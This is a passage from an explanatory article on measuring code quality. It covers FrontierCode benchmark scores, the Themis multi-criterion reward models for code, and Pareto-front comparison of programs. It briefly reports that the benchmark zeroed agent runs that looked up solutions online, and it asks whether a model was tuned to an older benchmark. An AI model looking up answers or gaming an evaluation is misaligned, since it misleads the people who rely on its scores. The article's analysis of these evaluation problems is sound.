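| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The models' scores are much further apart on the new version. Because the tasks, their size and the criteria all changed at once, the scores don't show how much of the fall came from stricter criteria rather than harder tasks.

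Cognition made SWE-2 and so has an interest in how it ranks. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. To its credit, Cognition still published that result.

The comparison with Kimi K3 makes it less likely that the drop came from Cognition tuning SWE-2 to the old benchmark. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. If the extra training had mostly improved its performance on version 1.1, SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new tasks, but the lead grew from 5.8 points to 6.2.

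Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination, so nobody else can inspect the blockers or try different weights. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other benchmarks, but they apply that figure to false positives alone in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent replication. The page notes that the models ran in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, which means a score reflects the agent program as well as the model. Version 1.1 also gave zero to any run that looked up the solution online, however good its code, so a score depends partly on how the agent behaved.

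### A scorer with separate criteria

FrontierCode needs a maintainer to write criteria for every task. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) instead trained reward models, which read a program and return a score. A user can ask the models to judge one or more of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

The training data contain more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one is better than the other on a particular criterion, plus over 110,000 pairs of general, non-code answers. Many of the code pairs come from changes that GitHub projects accepted, with the new version preferred. The resulting models have 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

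To test reward models, Paul and colleagues assembled about 8,900 further pairs of programs in eight programming languages. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. They tested more than 50 existing reward models and found that the models had limited ability to judge anything other than correctness. An existing reward model may therefore be a poor source of a general quality score, since its score may mostly reflect whether the code looks correct.

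Training one model on several criteria can cause interference, where learning to judge one makes it worse at judging another. A longer program might be better when a pair is compared on speed but worse when a pair is compared on readability, so the training examples can seem contradictory if the criterion isn't specified. Paul and colleagues reduced this problem by including a written description of the criterion with each pair. They report minimal interference and conclude that learning the other criteria need not make a model worse at judging correctness.

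That result is about judging code, not writing it. A model may recognise that one program is faster and another clearer, even when no available program is both. Preference accuracy also measures only whether the model picks the better program, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the gap between two scores corresponds to any number of seconds or megabytes.

Themis returns one number even when a user asks about several criteria at once. It must therefore weigh the criteria against each other, presumably in a way it learned from its training pairs, and the user can't inspect this weighting as they could with a weighted sum. Asking for a separate score on each criterion avoids this problem. The main advantage of a model like Themis is that it can score code that is difficult to run, such as a fragment of a large project. If the code can be run, measuring its time and memory use is more reliable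 than asking a model to estimate them.

### Comparing without weights

Evaluators can also compare programs without choosing weights. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front. Someone who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose a program outside the front.

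This example compares four correct solutions to the pair-sum task, including a version of `two_ends` that sorts the list in place. The figures are again for 10,000 numbers with no matching pair.

| Program | Steps | Extra memory | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `running_set` | 10,000 | About 524 KB | 7 |
| `two_ends`, sorting in place | About 140,000 | Up to 40 KB | 12 |
| `nested_loops` | 49,995,000 | Almost none | 6 |
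| `slice_search` | 49,995,000, plus copying | Up to 80 KB | 2 |

`two_ends` dominates `slice_search` on steps and memory, and the other three programs form the Pareto front. If line count is also measured, `slice_search` joins them because it is the shortest. The incorrect `whole_set` would also be on this front, because it takes as few steps as `running_set` and has only two lines. A Pareto comparison therefore needs a correctness gate, just as a weighted sum does.

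Comparing programs on more measures rules out fewer of them. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Gemini had the highest correctness, Claude the lowest complexity, GPT-4 the shortest median running time and Grok the lowest memory allocation, so all four models are on the front. Fronts are more useful with two measures, as when Cognition plots FrontierCode scores against cost to show which models are worth considering at each price.

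A front can also contain good compromises that would never rank first under a weighted sum. Suppose the earlier example also included a program C that scores 0.5 on time and 0.75 on memory. Neither A nor B dominates C, since C is faster than A and uses less memory than B. But whatever the weights, either A or B scores higher than C. For instance, at the weights where A and B tie, both score about 0.69 and C scores about 0.65.

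Minimum requirements can pick out such a program. If a team requires scores of at least 0.4 for time and 0.7 for memory, A is too slow and B uses too much memory, which leaves only C. This approach is closer to that of ISO/IEC 25010, which treats efficiency as meeting stated needs.
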